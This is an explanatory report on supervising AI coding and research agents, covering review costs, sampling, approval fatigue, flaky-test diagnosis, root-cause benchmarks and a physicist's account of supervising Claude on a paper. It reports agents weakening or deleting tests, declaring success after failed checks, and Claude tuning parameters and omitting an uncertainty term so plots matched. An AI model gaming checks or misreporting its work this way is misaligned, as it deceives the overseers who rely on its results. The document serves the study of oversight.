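A supervisor can check whether a statement is too weak by looking for a useless program that would satisfy it. Suppose an agent proves that its sorting program always produces a list in the right order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list would also meet that requirement. The statement must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input, and the proof checker will not detect that this condition is missing.

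## When to check and how much

A supervisor can read one formal statement closely, but cannot give the same attention to every claim that several agents produce in a day. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a team's capacity for review does not grow just because its agents write more code. Dropping approvals during a run saves less work than it seems to because, as Shi and DiFranzo observe, someone still has to set the agent's authority beforehand and validate or repair its work afterwards. Since time for supervision is limited, the supervisor has to decide which claims to check and when.

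### Before, during and after the work

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well coding agents perform ordinary research tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use software agents in their jobs. Both studies distinguish between steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it while it runs and auditing its work afterwards.

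| Practice | What it caught or prevented | What it cost | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Failures that people had seen before, and unsuitable plans | Time spent writing instructions and revising plans | Failures nobody expected, and departures from the plan |
| Monitoring | Runs that had visibly gone off course | Attention during the run, and often a restart | Small errors in plausible output |
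| Auditing | A correct-looking number from a wrong method | Reading long records and unfamiliar code | Errors that passed the tests, and harm already done |

The developers steered their agents with standing instructions, lists of things never to delete and plans that they revised with the agent. Many split the work into small pieces that they could test separately. They found it hardest to judge how much detail an agent needed, and the laboratory had the same problem. Its minimal prompts gave only the goal, the data and the desired output, while its maximal prompts added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the maximal prompt but used more tokens.

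The laboratory also worried that a detailed prompt would give away the solution. That concern applies when testing the agent's ability, but a supervisor who wants a correct result has no reason to withhold the method. In a user study, He and colleagues found that people can effectively inspect and correct the plans of multi-agent systems, though whether it is worthwhile depends on the effort and risk involved.

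The developers rarely monitored their agents and noticed trouble mainly from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Some found that correcting an agent halfway through did not work. One developer would stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

The laboratory's lead researcher used a simple plot to check an analysis of how flies walk. A walking fly's left and right front legs alternate, so their two curves should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, something went wrong before the agent began to label the steps. But the plot could not reveal a shift of one video frame, which can occur when data passes between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. The curves would still alternate, but every label would be one frame off. Passi and Singh call this kind of check "monitoring", although the team did not watch its agents continuously.

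In one case, auditing an agent's work caught an error that checking its output had missed. The agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly was close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin, and the team counted the run as a success until they reviewed how the agent had reached the number. An instruction to "average each fly first" might have prevented the error, but only if someone had foreseen it.

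Audits of this kind are slow. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer a single question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The developers also had to reread the code after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else. To save time, many skimmed the output, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or assumed that the agent had followed its plan. They checked prototypes lightly, but one developer working on a larger system read and approved every line.

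These studies show what supervision involves but not how many errors each practice catches. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most of the tasks were small enough that monitoring was unnecessary. Passi worked on both studies, so their similar categories don't independently support each other.

### Whether one claim is worth checking

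A check is worth its cost when

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability that the claim is wrong, d the chance that the check reveals the error if there is one, L the loss that finding it would avoid, and c the cost of the check. L and c must be in the same unit, such as minutes of work.

In the accuracy example, suppose the supervisor thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent is wrong about the duplicates. Comparing the message counts in the two logs takes 5 minutes and has an 80% chance of exposing the mistake, which would save 240 minutes of misdirected work. The expected saving is 0.3 × 0.8 × 240, or about 58 minutes, so the check is well worth making. Rerunning the agent's final evaluation might take only one minute, but it isn't worth doing because it could not expose the mistake, which puts d close to zero.

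Some checks take so little effort that they are worth running on every claim. *VReAct* (2026) describes a pilot study of an agent with a verification layer, in which ordinary code with no model calls produced eight of the nine corrections. A script that compares the names of two test files is one such check.

L shrinks as the run continues and errors tend to enter early, so the same check is usually worth more near the start.

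Nobody knows p exactly, but results from similar work can provide a starting point. Kosmos's interpretations, for example, were wrong about three times as often as its data analyses. When a check raises false alarms, people also spend time investigating claims that were right.

### Claims that support other claims

When a claim is wrong, the work that depends on it may have to be redone too. Suppose the accuracy agent had also reported that messages about billing were affected most. Its claims would then form a small tree, each depending on the claim named in the second column. For simplicity, assume that each claim has a 10% chance of being wrong for reasons of its own, and that a check takes 10 minutes and finds 80% of errors.

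| Claim | Rests on | Work on this claim | Work lost if it is wrong | Expected saving from a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Monday's and Thursday's scores are comparable | None | 5 min | 265 min | 21.2 min |
| B. Removing duplicates lowered accuracy | A | 20 min | 200 min | 16.0 min |
| C. Restoring Monday's data repairs the model | B | 120 min | 120 min | 9.6 min |
| D. The software should block the removal of duplicates | B | 60 min | 60 min | 4.8 min |
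| E. Messages about billing suffered most | A | 60 min | 60 min | 4.8 min |

Only the checks on A and B save more time than the 10 minutes they take. A takes the least work to establish but is the most valuable to check, because the other four claims depend on it. The check on A should also come first, since if A is wrong, there is no point in checking the others as they stand.

The agent in the example assumed A, that the two scores were comparable, but never wrote it down, so a supervisor who checked only the written claims would have missed it. Asking what must be true for a claim to hold can reveal such assumptions.

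The table includes only the agent's lost work. For claim D, that is the hour the agent spent writing the rule, but the rule could also waste the time of colleagues who later try to clean their data. If the total loss exceeded 125 minutes, checking D would be worthwhile too. This supports Shi and DiFranzo's advice to place checkpoints before changes that are hard to reverse or that affect people other than the user.

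### What a random sample can establish

A long report may contain hundreds of claims that are not worth checking one by one. A random sample can limit how many of them are likely to be wrong. If 5% of the claims were wrong, the probability that n randomly chosen claims would all be right is 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 59:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If a supervisor checks 59 random claims and finds no errors, that supports an error rate below 5% at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 1% takes 299 claims with no errors. A supervisor who wants to allow for one error in the sample and still support a rate below 5% has to plan to check 93 claims from the start. These figures assume a large pool of claims. If a report has only 100 claims, checking 45 and finding no errors is enough to support a total of fewer than five errors.

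The calculation also assumes that the check catches every error. If a reviewer caught only 39% of errors, the share of silent defects that participants fixed in the coding study, they would have to check 153 claims without finding an error to support the same 5% limit.

Finding no errors in a random sample of 59 claims gives little protection against one wrong central claim. Suppose a report contains 200 claims and only the one that supports its conclusion is wrong. The error rate is 0.5%, well below the limit, but the conclusion is unsupported. A random sample of 59 will miss that claim about 70% of the time. Because random sampling is as likely to pick a minor claim as a central one, a supervisor should check the central claims individually and sample the rest.

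### Measuring an agent by the review it needs

If an agent's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, people could review only the low-confidence answers. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much review an agent needs. Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), a testing method from the company Scale AI, treats the agent and its human reviewers as one system and looks for the cheapest review policy that reaches a required reliability.

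Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a scan, and stated its confidence. The policy accepted answers above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a person. The reliability of the whole system is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is now the share of answers accepted without review, a the accuracy of those answers, and h the share of reviewed cases that end with a correct answer. The researchers chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent qualified only if the lower 95% confidence limit on R reached the target of 76%.

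| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate at which the agent still qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The two agents differed by only 0.3 percentage points in unaided accuracy, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review. Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The published figures imply that about 84% of its accepted answers were correct, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. If Sonnet 5's unaided accuracy was the same in both halves, a reviewer choosing its cases at random would have had to check about 75% of them to reach the same 85.6%.

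A conventional benchmark would rank these agents equally. An agent gets credit under READY for being less confident when it is wrong, and the benefit is expressed in reviewers' time. The result also depends on the quality of human review. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to the ability to rank answers by confidence, so a buyer cannot infer one from the other.

The main weakness is that no clinicians reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would produce the right answer 90% of the time, which looks optimistic given how often people missed errors in the studies of reviewers. The last row of the table partly addresses this by showing how far that rate could fall.

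The share of review needed to meet a single target is also a noisy measure, because some agents state only a few confidence levels. Qwen-3.7-Plus needed 61.9% review and MiniMax-M3 only 33.9%, although they were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence was more informative. Qwen's nearest usable confidence threshold was much stricter than the target required. The small number of confidence levels does not explain Sonnet 5's advantage over GPT-5.4, since Sonnet 5 had both less review and higher estimated reliability.

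READY also found that GLM-5.2 seemed to need little review, since it sent only 10.9% of cases to people. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, but it did not qualify because the lower confidence limit was only 72.5%. A similar test of intermediate findings would be harder to build because it would need many comparable cases with known answers.

### Testing whether people understand the work

A team can approve every result and still be unable to explain what its agents did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes testing the people responsible for the agents' work at companies that develop the most advanced AI models. An independent auditor would select a contribution, such as an experiment and its conclusions, and question the people who directed and accepted it.

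The process has six stages:

1. Auditors learn how the organisation and its systems work.
2. They follow its research and watch for signs of declining human attention.
3. They choose contributions at random, by importance or because of warning signs.
4. They study the records, hold a meeting with the contributors and grade their understanding.
5. The organisation responds to the findings and may appeal.
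6. A review board examines trends and updates the process.

The meeting resembles a thesis defence and would last up to perhaps ninety minutes. Contributors may use AI tools to find and display material but not to analyse it or produce answers. They get little notice, which makes it harder to learn the material just for the audit. Each important aspect needs at least one person who can answer questions about it, but no one has to know everything.

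The grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. A single critical gap in knowledge is enough for a failure, and the company must then pause the release of anything that depends on the contribution until the team closes the gap. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release systems and have to withdraw affected releases.

The number of audits needed is calculated the same way as the sample of 59 claims. If 5% of contributions would fail an audit, 45 random audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, and 90 have a 99% chance. If 25% would fail, 17 audits are enough for a 99% chance.

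Bodkin and colleagues argue that reviewers' attention is declining, based on public code from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for changes with signs of AI use and 46% for other changes. The drop suggests less scrutiny, but longer or more repetitive code could also get fewer comments per line.

Nobody has yet tried the audits in a company, and the grading rules are untested. The proposed pilot would run 22 audits over about three months, with a target of at least 90% agreement between auditors. It would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of staff time. If the pilot found few gaps, it could not show whether the staff understood their work well or the audits missed gaps.

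A pass would not mean that the findings were right. The grading rules do not count errors of scientific judgement as failures of comprehension, and they require less depth on findings than on design and code. The audits would still help supervision, because people who can explain how a result came about are better able to question it.

### Fixed checkpoints or review triggered by risk

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common ways to involve a person in an agent's run. The agent can ask for approval before each consequential action, show its results before continuing, or stop only when there is a sign of risk, such as low confidence or an irreversible step.

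Frequent checks can tire the people who do them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission. In an experiment, the company's research vendor replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

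The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Even so, the gap is large enough to make constant approval a poor defence against dangerous commands.

Other evidence suggests that scrutiny declines with repetition. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked people who review code changes written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points over time, the rate rose for 65% and fell for 35%. Better agents could explain some of the increase, but the study's analysis of reviewers' comments points more towards habit. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a tiring reviewer to show that asking a person to review everything can be less safe than asking them to review a selection, though it did not test this on people.

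Reviewing an agent's work only when something looks risky saves attention, but a mistaken explanation is harder to recognise as a risk than a dangerous command is. For example, the accuracy agent's note about duplicates would probably not have triggered a review.

A few fixed checkpoints are therefore worth keeping for interpretations, even if triggers handle most actions. They are most useful when the agent proposes a plan, before it acts on a supposed cause, and before its conclusion leaves the team. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of permission requests. Some of those rejections may reflect preference, but the figure suggests that people engage with a decision when it is substantial and comes up only occasionally. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar move away from simple approval in major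 agent platforms, such as Amazon's, which lets a person change an action or add context before it goes ahead.

A supervisor also needs to know what the triggers and reviewers miss. Checking a random sample of work that triggered nothing can reveal what the triggers miss. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing reviewers by planting known errors among the items they review and counting how many of those errors they catch. It also recommends limiting each reviewer's workload and pausing low-priority agents when the queue grows too long.

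Reviewers' catch rate on planted errors gives a measured value for d. If reviewers caught 8 of 20, d would be about 0.4, with a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.61. At 0.4, half the rate assumed in the tree of claims, only the check on whether the two scores were comparable would still save more time than the 10 minutes it takes.

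## Supervising a debugging task

In debugging, unlike in many other tasks, a supervisor can use the failure itself to test the agent's explanation. If the agent has found the cause, someone should be able to bring the failure back, stop it and bring it back again. Agents often leave this test out of their reports and say only that the bug is fixed. That statement contains four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

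| Claim | Evidence it needs | What agents often offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reproduced the failure | The reported error, on unchanged code, from a command that anyone can run again | A description of the error, or a different error |
| This is the cause | A result that would have come out differently under another cause | An explanation that fits the code or the error message |
| This change removes the failure | Failures without the change and passes with it, over enough runs | A few passes after the change |
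| Nothing else broke | Passes on the old, unaltered tests, and a review by someone who knows the code | A passing test run, sometimes after the agent has weakened a test |

The claim about the cause is the easiest to get wrong unnoticed, because it can be false when the other three are true.

### A test that fails one time in five

Suppose an online shop's software has a file of five tests, which run in random order. One of them, the stock test, places an order and checks that the stock count falls by one. It fails about one time in five even though nobody has changed the code. Programmers call such a test flaky.

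A supervisor asks an agent to fix a test that sometimes fails. The agent sees that the software updates the stock count in the background and concludes that the test sometimes reads the count too early. This would be a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first. The agent adds a retry, so that a failed check runs again after two seconds. It then runs the tests five times, sees five passes and reports that it has fixed a race condition.

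If the change had no effect, each run would still pass with probability 0.8, and the probability of n passes in a row would be 0.8ⁿ:

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, 0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055, 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044

Without a fix, there is therefore a 33% chance of five passes in a row, and it takes 14 to bring the chance below 5%. Five passes are about 3 times as likely if the failure has gone as if nothing has changed, and 14 passes are about 23 times as likely.

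The one-in-five failure rate is an estimate. If it came from 4 failures in 20 runs, the 95% interval runs from 8% to 42%, and at 8% the supervisor would need 36 passes. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Uber that runs a flaky test 1,000 times to reproduce the failure and another 1,000 times after a repair, all of which must pass. Even so, a test that still failed one time in a thousand would have a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 runs.

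More runs would not establish the agent's claim, however, because a retry can reduce failures without fixing the fault. If each attempt failed independently 20% of the time, a test with one retry would fail only when both attempts did, or 4% of the time. Even with the fault unfixed, the test would pass five times in a row 82% of the time and 14 times in a row 56% of the time.

### Telling one cause from another

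In this example, the agent is wrong about the cause. The stock test already waits for the background update, in a function the agent never opened. The failures come from a cache, which stores recent stock counts for one second. One of the other four tests leaves an old count in the cache, while the remaining three clear it when they finish. The stock test fails whenever it runs immediately after the test that leaves the old count, which happens one time in five when the five tests run in random order. The retry always passes because the stored count expires during the two-second wait.

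A reviewer can separate the two explanations by working out what each one predicts.

| What the reviewer does | Prediction if there is a race | Prediction if another test leaves an old count |
|---|---|---|
| Run the original tests in random order | Fails about one time in five | Fails about one time in five |
| Add the retry, then remove it | Failures stop, then return | Failures stop, then return |
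| Slow the background update by a second | Fails almost every time | Still fails about one time in five |
| Run the stock test alone | Still fails about one time in five | Never fails |
| Run the careless test immediately before it | Still fails about one time in five | Fails every time |

Running the original tests shows that there is a failure to fix, and 14 runs have a 96% chance of producing at least one. Removing the retry confirms that the retry suppresses the failure. Neither result identifies the cause, since a wait would help in both cases, so an agent could pass both checks honestly and still have the wrong diagnosis.

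Slowing the update tests another prediction of the agent's explanation, and running the stock test alone tests the rival explanation. If the stock test passes 14 times alone, a race that causes failures one time in five becomes unlikely, though some races appear only when other work keeps the machine busy. The best check is to force the order, because the occasional failure then happens every time. After the real repair, which is to clear the cache, a single pass in that order is better evidence than 14 passes in random order.

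Li and colleagues built a similar check into FlakyGuard. FlakyGuard first runs the suspect test alone. If the test never fails, it runs the whole group in case another test interferes.

A race condition is a reasonable first guess about the cause of a flaky test, but it needs testing. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (2026) found that concurrency (operations running at the same time) was the most common cause in the database system SAP HANA, but it appeared in only 130 of 559 issue reports (23%). An earlier study of 51 open-source projects, cited in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), lists the three main causes as concurrency, waiting for background operations, and dependence on test order.

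Supervisors may encounter flaky tests more often as agents write more tests. In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), an automatic scan flagged 43.5% of agent-written tests as possibly flaky, compared with 30.1% of tests written by people. The scan looks for suspicious patterns, so not every flagged test is flaky.

### Tests that repeat the agent's mistake

An agent can also make a test pass by weakening what it checks. Li and colleagues give an example in which a test sometimes finished before a background operation had made an expected call. A model that saw only the test code first tried to delete the expectation. When that did not work, it removed the flakiness by letting the test pass even if the call was never made. FlakyGuard's repair instead made the test wait for the operation to finish. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) also reports that agents weakened checks and deleted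 a test case to get a passing result.

A supervisor can catch this by reading the changes to the test files before reading the changes to the program. Rerunning the tests will not reveal it. Developers accepted 51.8% of the repairs FlakyGuard sent them, all of which had passed every run.

A new test is harder to judge because it may be based on the agent's misreading. In *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, Park (2026) measured how useful such checks are. Park works at Turing, a company that supplies data for training and evaluating AI models. Ten combinations of model and harness each attempted 45 hard command-line tasks eight times, and 2,980 of the 3,600 attempts failed because of something the agent did.

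| What the agent did | Successful attempts | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ran a command to check its work | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Claimed success | 80.6% | 84.3% |
| Expressed doubt or mentioned a gap | 7.1% | 3.7% |

Agents ran checks about as often when they failed as when they succeeded (a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1), so a supervisor who knows only that an agent ran a check learns almost nothing about whether it succeeded. In 65.4% of the failures, the agent ran its own checks, took them as passed and declared the task complete. Turing chose the tasks for their difficulty, so the failure rate does not carry over to routine work, but the result is still a reason to be wary of treating a check as evidence of success.

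In one of Park's cases, a program had to give the same output regardless of how it divided its work among parallel tasks. The agent ran it 100 times and correctly reported 100 identical outputs. But every run had divided the work the same way, and the output changed when the grader divided it differently. Similarly, if the agent had fixed the order of the five tests, the stock test could have passed 100 times only because the careless test never ran just before it.

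A new test should fail on the old code, or it is not testing the bug. That check is not enough, because a test based on a misreading of the bug can also fail on the old code and then pass on a wrong repair. The expected result therefore has to come from a separate source, such as the original bug report, the specification or a person who knows what the software should do.

### Right answers without the evidence

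Several recent benchmarks test whether agents can find the root cause of a software incident, the original fault behind the visible symptom. The older ones score only the final answer. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) also recorded what the agent had looked at. They planted faults in working data systems and asked agents to name the faulty object, such as a table or a piece of code. They counted a correct answer as unsupported if the agent had opened fewer than half of the objects on the known path from the fault to the symptom.

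In the paper's main example, a dashboard reports daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because the system is using the previous day's exchange rates. One agent looks at the exchange rates and the payments that use them before naming the cause. Another reads only the dashboard figure and a log, then guesses the same cause, and an ordinary benchmark would give both agents full marks.

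On average, seven commercial models found the right cause in 48% of attempts, and 18% of a model's correct answers were unsupported. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found it in 69% of attempts, and 15% of its correct answers were unsupported. A correct but unsupported answer can still be useful, but a supervisor who does not already know the cause cannot tell it from a wrong guess.

Error messages seem to encourage guessing. All 75 unsupported correct answers came from cases with an error message, where they made up 23% of correct answers. In cases where a figure was wrong but no error appeared, all 105 correct answers had enough evidence. Kwok and colleagues then withheld the logs but kept the precise symptom, which hardly affected accuracy. When they also made the symptom vague, both accuracy and unsupported correct answers fell, which suggests that the agents were guessing the answer from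 the wording of the problem.

*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in incidents that spread across many separate services. Across 500 cases and 11 models, agents named at least one correct service 76.0% of the time, but connected it to the symptom by a verified path only 61.5% of the time. About 19% of the answers that named a correct service therefore lacked a sound explanation, close to DataTrace's 18%. Agents found the exact set of causes in only 20.7% of cases, so a high accuracy figure may depend on a loose definition of a correct answer.

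Both figures are approximate measures of bad reasoning. DataTrace allows for only one path of evidence per case, and Kwok and colleagues identify 7 of 64 tasks where a legitimate shorter route could count as unsupported. Opening an object also does not prove that the agent used it.

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, examined the explanations more closely, in 5,000 investigations of faults in a train-booking system built for research. The best combination, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, named the right service in 90.0% of cases. Lu and colleagues then compared the agent's account of how the fault spread with the real one, using the score

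F1 = 2 × correct links / (links reported + true links)

If a fault spread through three links and the agent reported three, two of them correctly, the score would be 2 × 2 / (3 + 3), or about 0.67. The highest average for any combination was also about 0.67, even counting only investigations that named the right service. Wrong or missing links may not matter to a supervisor who only needs to restart the faulty service, but they do matter if the team plans to change how the services depend on one another.

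Their analysis of failed investigations suggests what to look for in an explanation. The table gives the share in which each problem occurred.

| Problem | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (50 failures) | Qwen3.5-Plus (104 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Never compared the incident with normal operation | 26% | 52% |
| Claimed that one service affected another without testing the link | 54% | 68% |
| Blamed the loudest signal instead of the quieter cause | 42% | 33% |
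| Misunderstood what a measurement meant, for example by reversing cause and effect | 86% | 62% |

Other work has found agents confusing the symptom with the cause. In *AgentTrace* (2026), a model had to name the step at which an agent's run first went wrong. It made 173 mistakes, and in 47.4% of them it chose the step where the error became visible.

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent these failures by giving agents a profile of the available data and two checklists, one before they started and one before they answered. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations they tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. On one set of incidents, the share of runs with an untested link fell from 57% to 45%, but misunderstood measurements did not decline (12% before, 14% after). If this holds elsewhere, supervisors can leave much of the evidence-gathering to a checklist and should spend their own time on what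 the measurements mean.

### Replaying a failed run

The agents themselves also need debugging when they fail, and a supervisor may ask another model why a run went wrong. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested such diagnoses by acting on them. Their agents worked in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where they issued refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock records. A program checked the final state of every account and record, so no model had to judge the outcome.

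1. A second model reads the whole failed run and is told that it failed, but not why.
2. It picks one step and proposes one replacement action.
3. The software restores the exact state before that step and carries out the replacement.
4. The original agent continues alone, five times.
5. The software repeats the procedure from the same step with the agent's original action, as a placebo.

The score, which Canale and Soulis call causal repair, is

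share of successes after the replacement − share of successes after the original action

The placebo is needed for the same reason as the 14 passes. When the software restarted runs at random steps and changed nothing, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. Unless the placebo result is subtracted, a useless diagnosis could appear to have caused those recoveries.

In one run, an agent had calculated a customer's refunds but sent an inadequate email at step 43. Seven of the 13 models proposed a better email at that step, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five for the placebo, a causal repair of 80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42. The agent then failed all five continuations, compared with three successes in five for the placebo, so the change lowered the success rate by 60 points.

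Across 62 failures that the agents made consistently, causal repair scores ranged from 32.3 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 51.3 for Grok 4.7. The differences between models were too small to rank them. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku scored 47.4 with more reasoning. There were five failures that no model repaired, some of which may have needed more than one correction.

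Agreement with other models did not reliably indicate a good diagnosis. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step in 87% of cases, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth in causal repair. A supervisor who asks several models where a run went wrong should therefore still test the answer they agree on.

Canale and Soulis also tested live supervision. Five models watched 87 recorded runs, 62 of which failed and 25 of which succeeded. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the model could let the action proceed or replace it. The model could intervene only once per run and did not know how the run would end.

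| Model | Causal repair after the run | Causal repair during the run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | +3.2 |

These scores cover the 62 failing runs, and only GPT-6.1 Sol's difference is hard to explain by chance. Sol tended to intervene early and make the agent read another document, but the agent could still repeat its mistake afterward. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model tested only as a live supervisor, did about as well as Gemini. The supervisors raised false alarms in 1 to 8 of the 25 successful runs, with almost no harm in this setting. A team that wants a live monitor should therefore test candidates live rather than choose one by how well it explains past failures.

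As with the removal test in the shop example, a correction that works does not identify the original cause of the failure. If an agent skipped the refund policy at step 5 and paid the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step can let it recover. All the failures in the study came from small models in one simulated business, and replaying a run requires software that can restore its state exactly.

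*Chronicle* (2026) uses replay to help repair software that contains an agent. It reruns a recorded failure with selected parts of the program live and takes everything else from the record. On six recorded failures, the unrepaired version failed its tests, the repaired version passed, and deliberately damaged versions of the repair failed. The check on damaged repairs is a removal test that a team can keep and rerun after every later change.

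### Passing tests and usable code

When an agent claims that its fix broke nothing else, the evidence is usually that the project's existing tests pass. Code can pass those tests even though its behaviour has changed, as the SilentSwap tasks showed, and reviewers often miss silent defects. METR has measured a broader gap between code that passes tests and code that a project would accept.

In August 2025, METR gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the tests written by the projects' developers 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. They estimated that the four would need an average of 26 minutes of further work, mostly because of missing tests, poor documentation or untidy code. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours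 per task.

METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), relied on the judgement of four maintainers of such projects instead of METR's own. They reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. They also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change, and they approved only 68% of the human-written ones.

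That 68% reflects how strict and inconsistent reviewers are, so METR divided each model's approval rate by it. If maintainers would approve 34% of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted score would be 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than under the automatic tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. They rejected some changes for style, but others because they broke other code or did not solve the problem.

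Comparing the two studies does not show how much agents improved, because the tasks differed in size. The human versions of the later tasks changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier ones. The newest model in the follow-up was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. The agents also had only one attempt and never saw the reviewers' comments, whereas a developer would normally revise the code and submit it again. METR expects better instructions and feedback would resolve many of the objections.

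## Supervising a research task

A supervisor can check a bug fix by reproducing the failure and seeing whether the fix stops it. An open research question has no such test because nobody knows the answer yet, so the supervisor has to check the work in other ways, such as comparing it with a known special case or asking for a second calculation. In March 2026, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz gave a detailed account of supervising Claude Opus 4.5 as it wrote a theoretical physics paper in the last two weeks of December 2025.

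### A physics paper written through prompts

The paper is about the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. Physicists describe its shape with a number called the C-parameter. The usual approximations give meaningless results at a kink in the C-parameter's distribution called the Sudakov shoulder, and the project was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz chose a problem that a second-year graduate student might get, with established methods and a clear end point. Schwartz was also confident of being able to do the calculation alone, which most people who supervise agents cannot count on.

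Schwartz gave Claude only written instructions and never edited a file directly. Every leading model had failed when asked for the whole paper in a single prompt, so the work began with a plan. Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each drafted one, the models merged the best ideas, and Claude divided the result into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude then worked through the tasks in order, writing a notes file for each task and a summary for each stage. It read its previous summary before continuing.

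This structure made omissions easy to see. When Claude announced that it was ready for the second stage, Schwartz could tell from the plan that it had done only 7 of the first stage's 14 tasks. Once Claude started drafting, Schwartz told it before each new section to go through the notes files one at a time and confirm that the draft included their results. This often turned up formulas in the draft that differed from the notes. But both checks compare Claude's work with other work by Claude, so they would miss a formula that was wrong in the notes.

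After three days, Claude had finished 65 tasks and produced a 20-page draft that looked professional, with plots that matched expectations. Schwartz then read the draft carefully and asked about a suspicious term containing the logarithm of 3. Claude replied that it had been "masking the problem". It had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors that made them disagree. The match between theory and simulation was poor evidence for the theory, because Claude would have produced it whether or not the theory was right.

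A later plot had a similar fault. Schwartz had asked for an uncertainty band that combined three standard kinds of variation. Claude decided that one kind was too large and left it out, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. By then, Claude no longer found any mistakes when asked to look for them. Schwartz writes that Claude faked results and hoped nobody would notice. The altered band was misleading, but the account offers no evidence of what Claude intended.

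The most damaging error was in the paper's central formula, the factorization formula, which splits the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately. Claude had carried over part of it from a different physical system without adapting it. Every later result depended on this formula, and it looked natural enough that Schwartz also missed the error at first. Schwartz spent hours confirming where the fault lay, then gave Claude a short instruction saying that one part of the formula was wrong and that it should derive the missing function from first principles. Claude did so and recalculated the results. Factorization was the third of the seven stages, so a check at the end of that stage could have caught the error before four more stages were built on it, although Schwartz might have missed it then too.

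Claude also did not know which tests a physicist would apply to such a result, so Schwartz had to name them. One test checks that the answer does not depend on an arbitrary scale introduced during the calculation, and another checks that it reduces to a known, simpler result under the right conditions. Each test revealed bugs in the equations or the code. Claude ran each one in about five minutes, while a student who did not know the method might have needed two weeks. When Claude chose how to verify its own work, it had written documents that "verified" the formulas with coefficients that were not in the paper.

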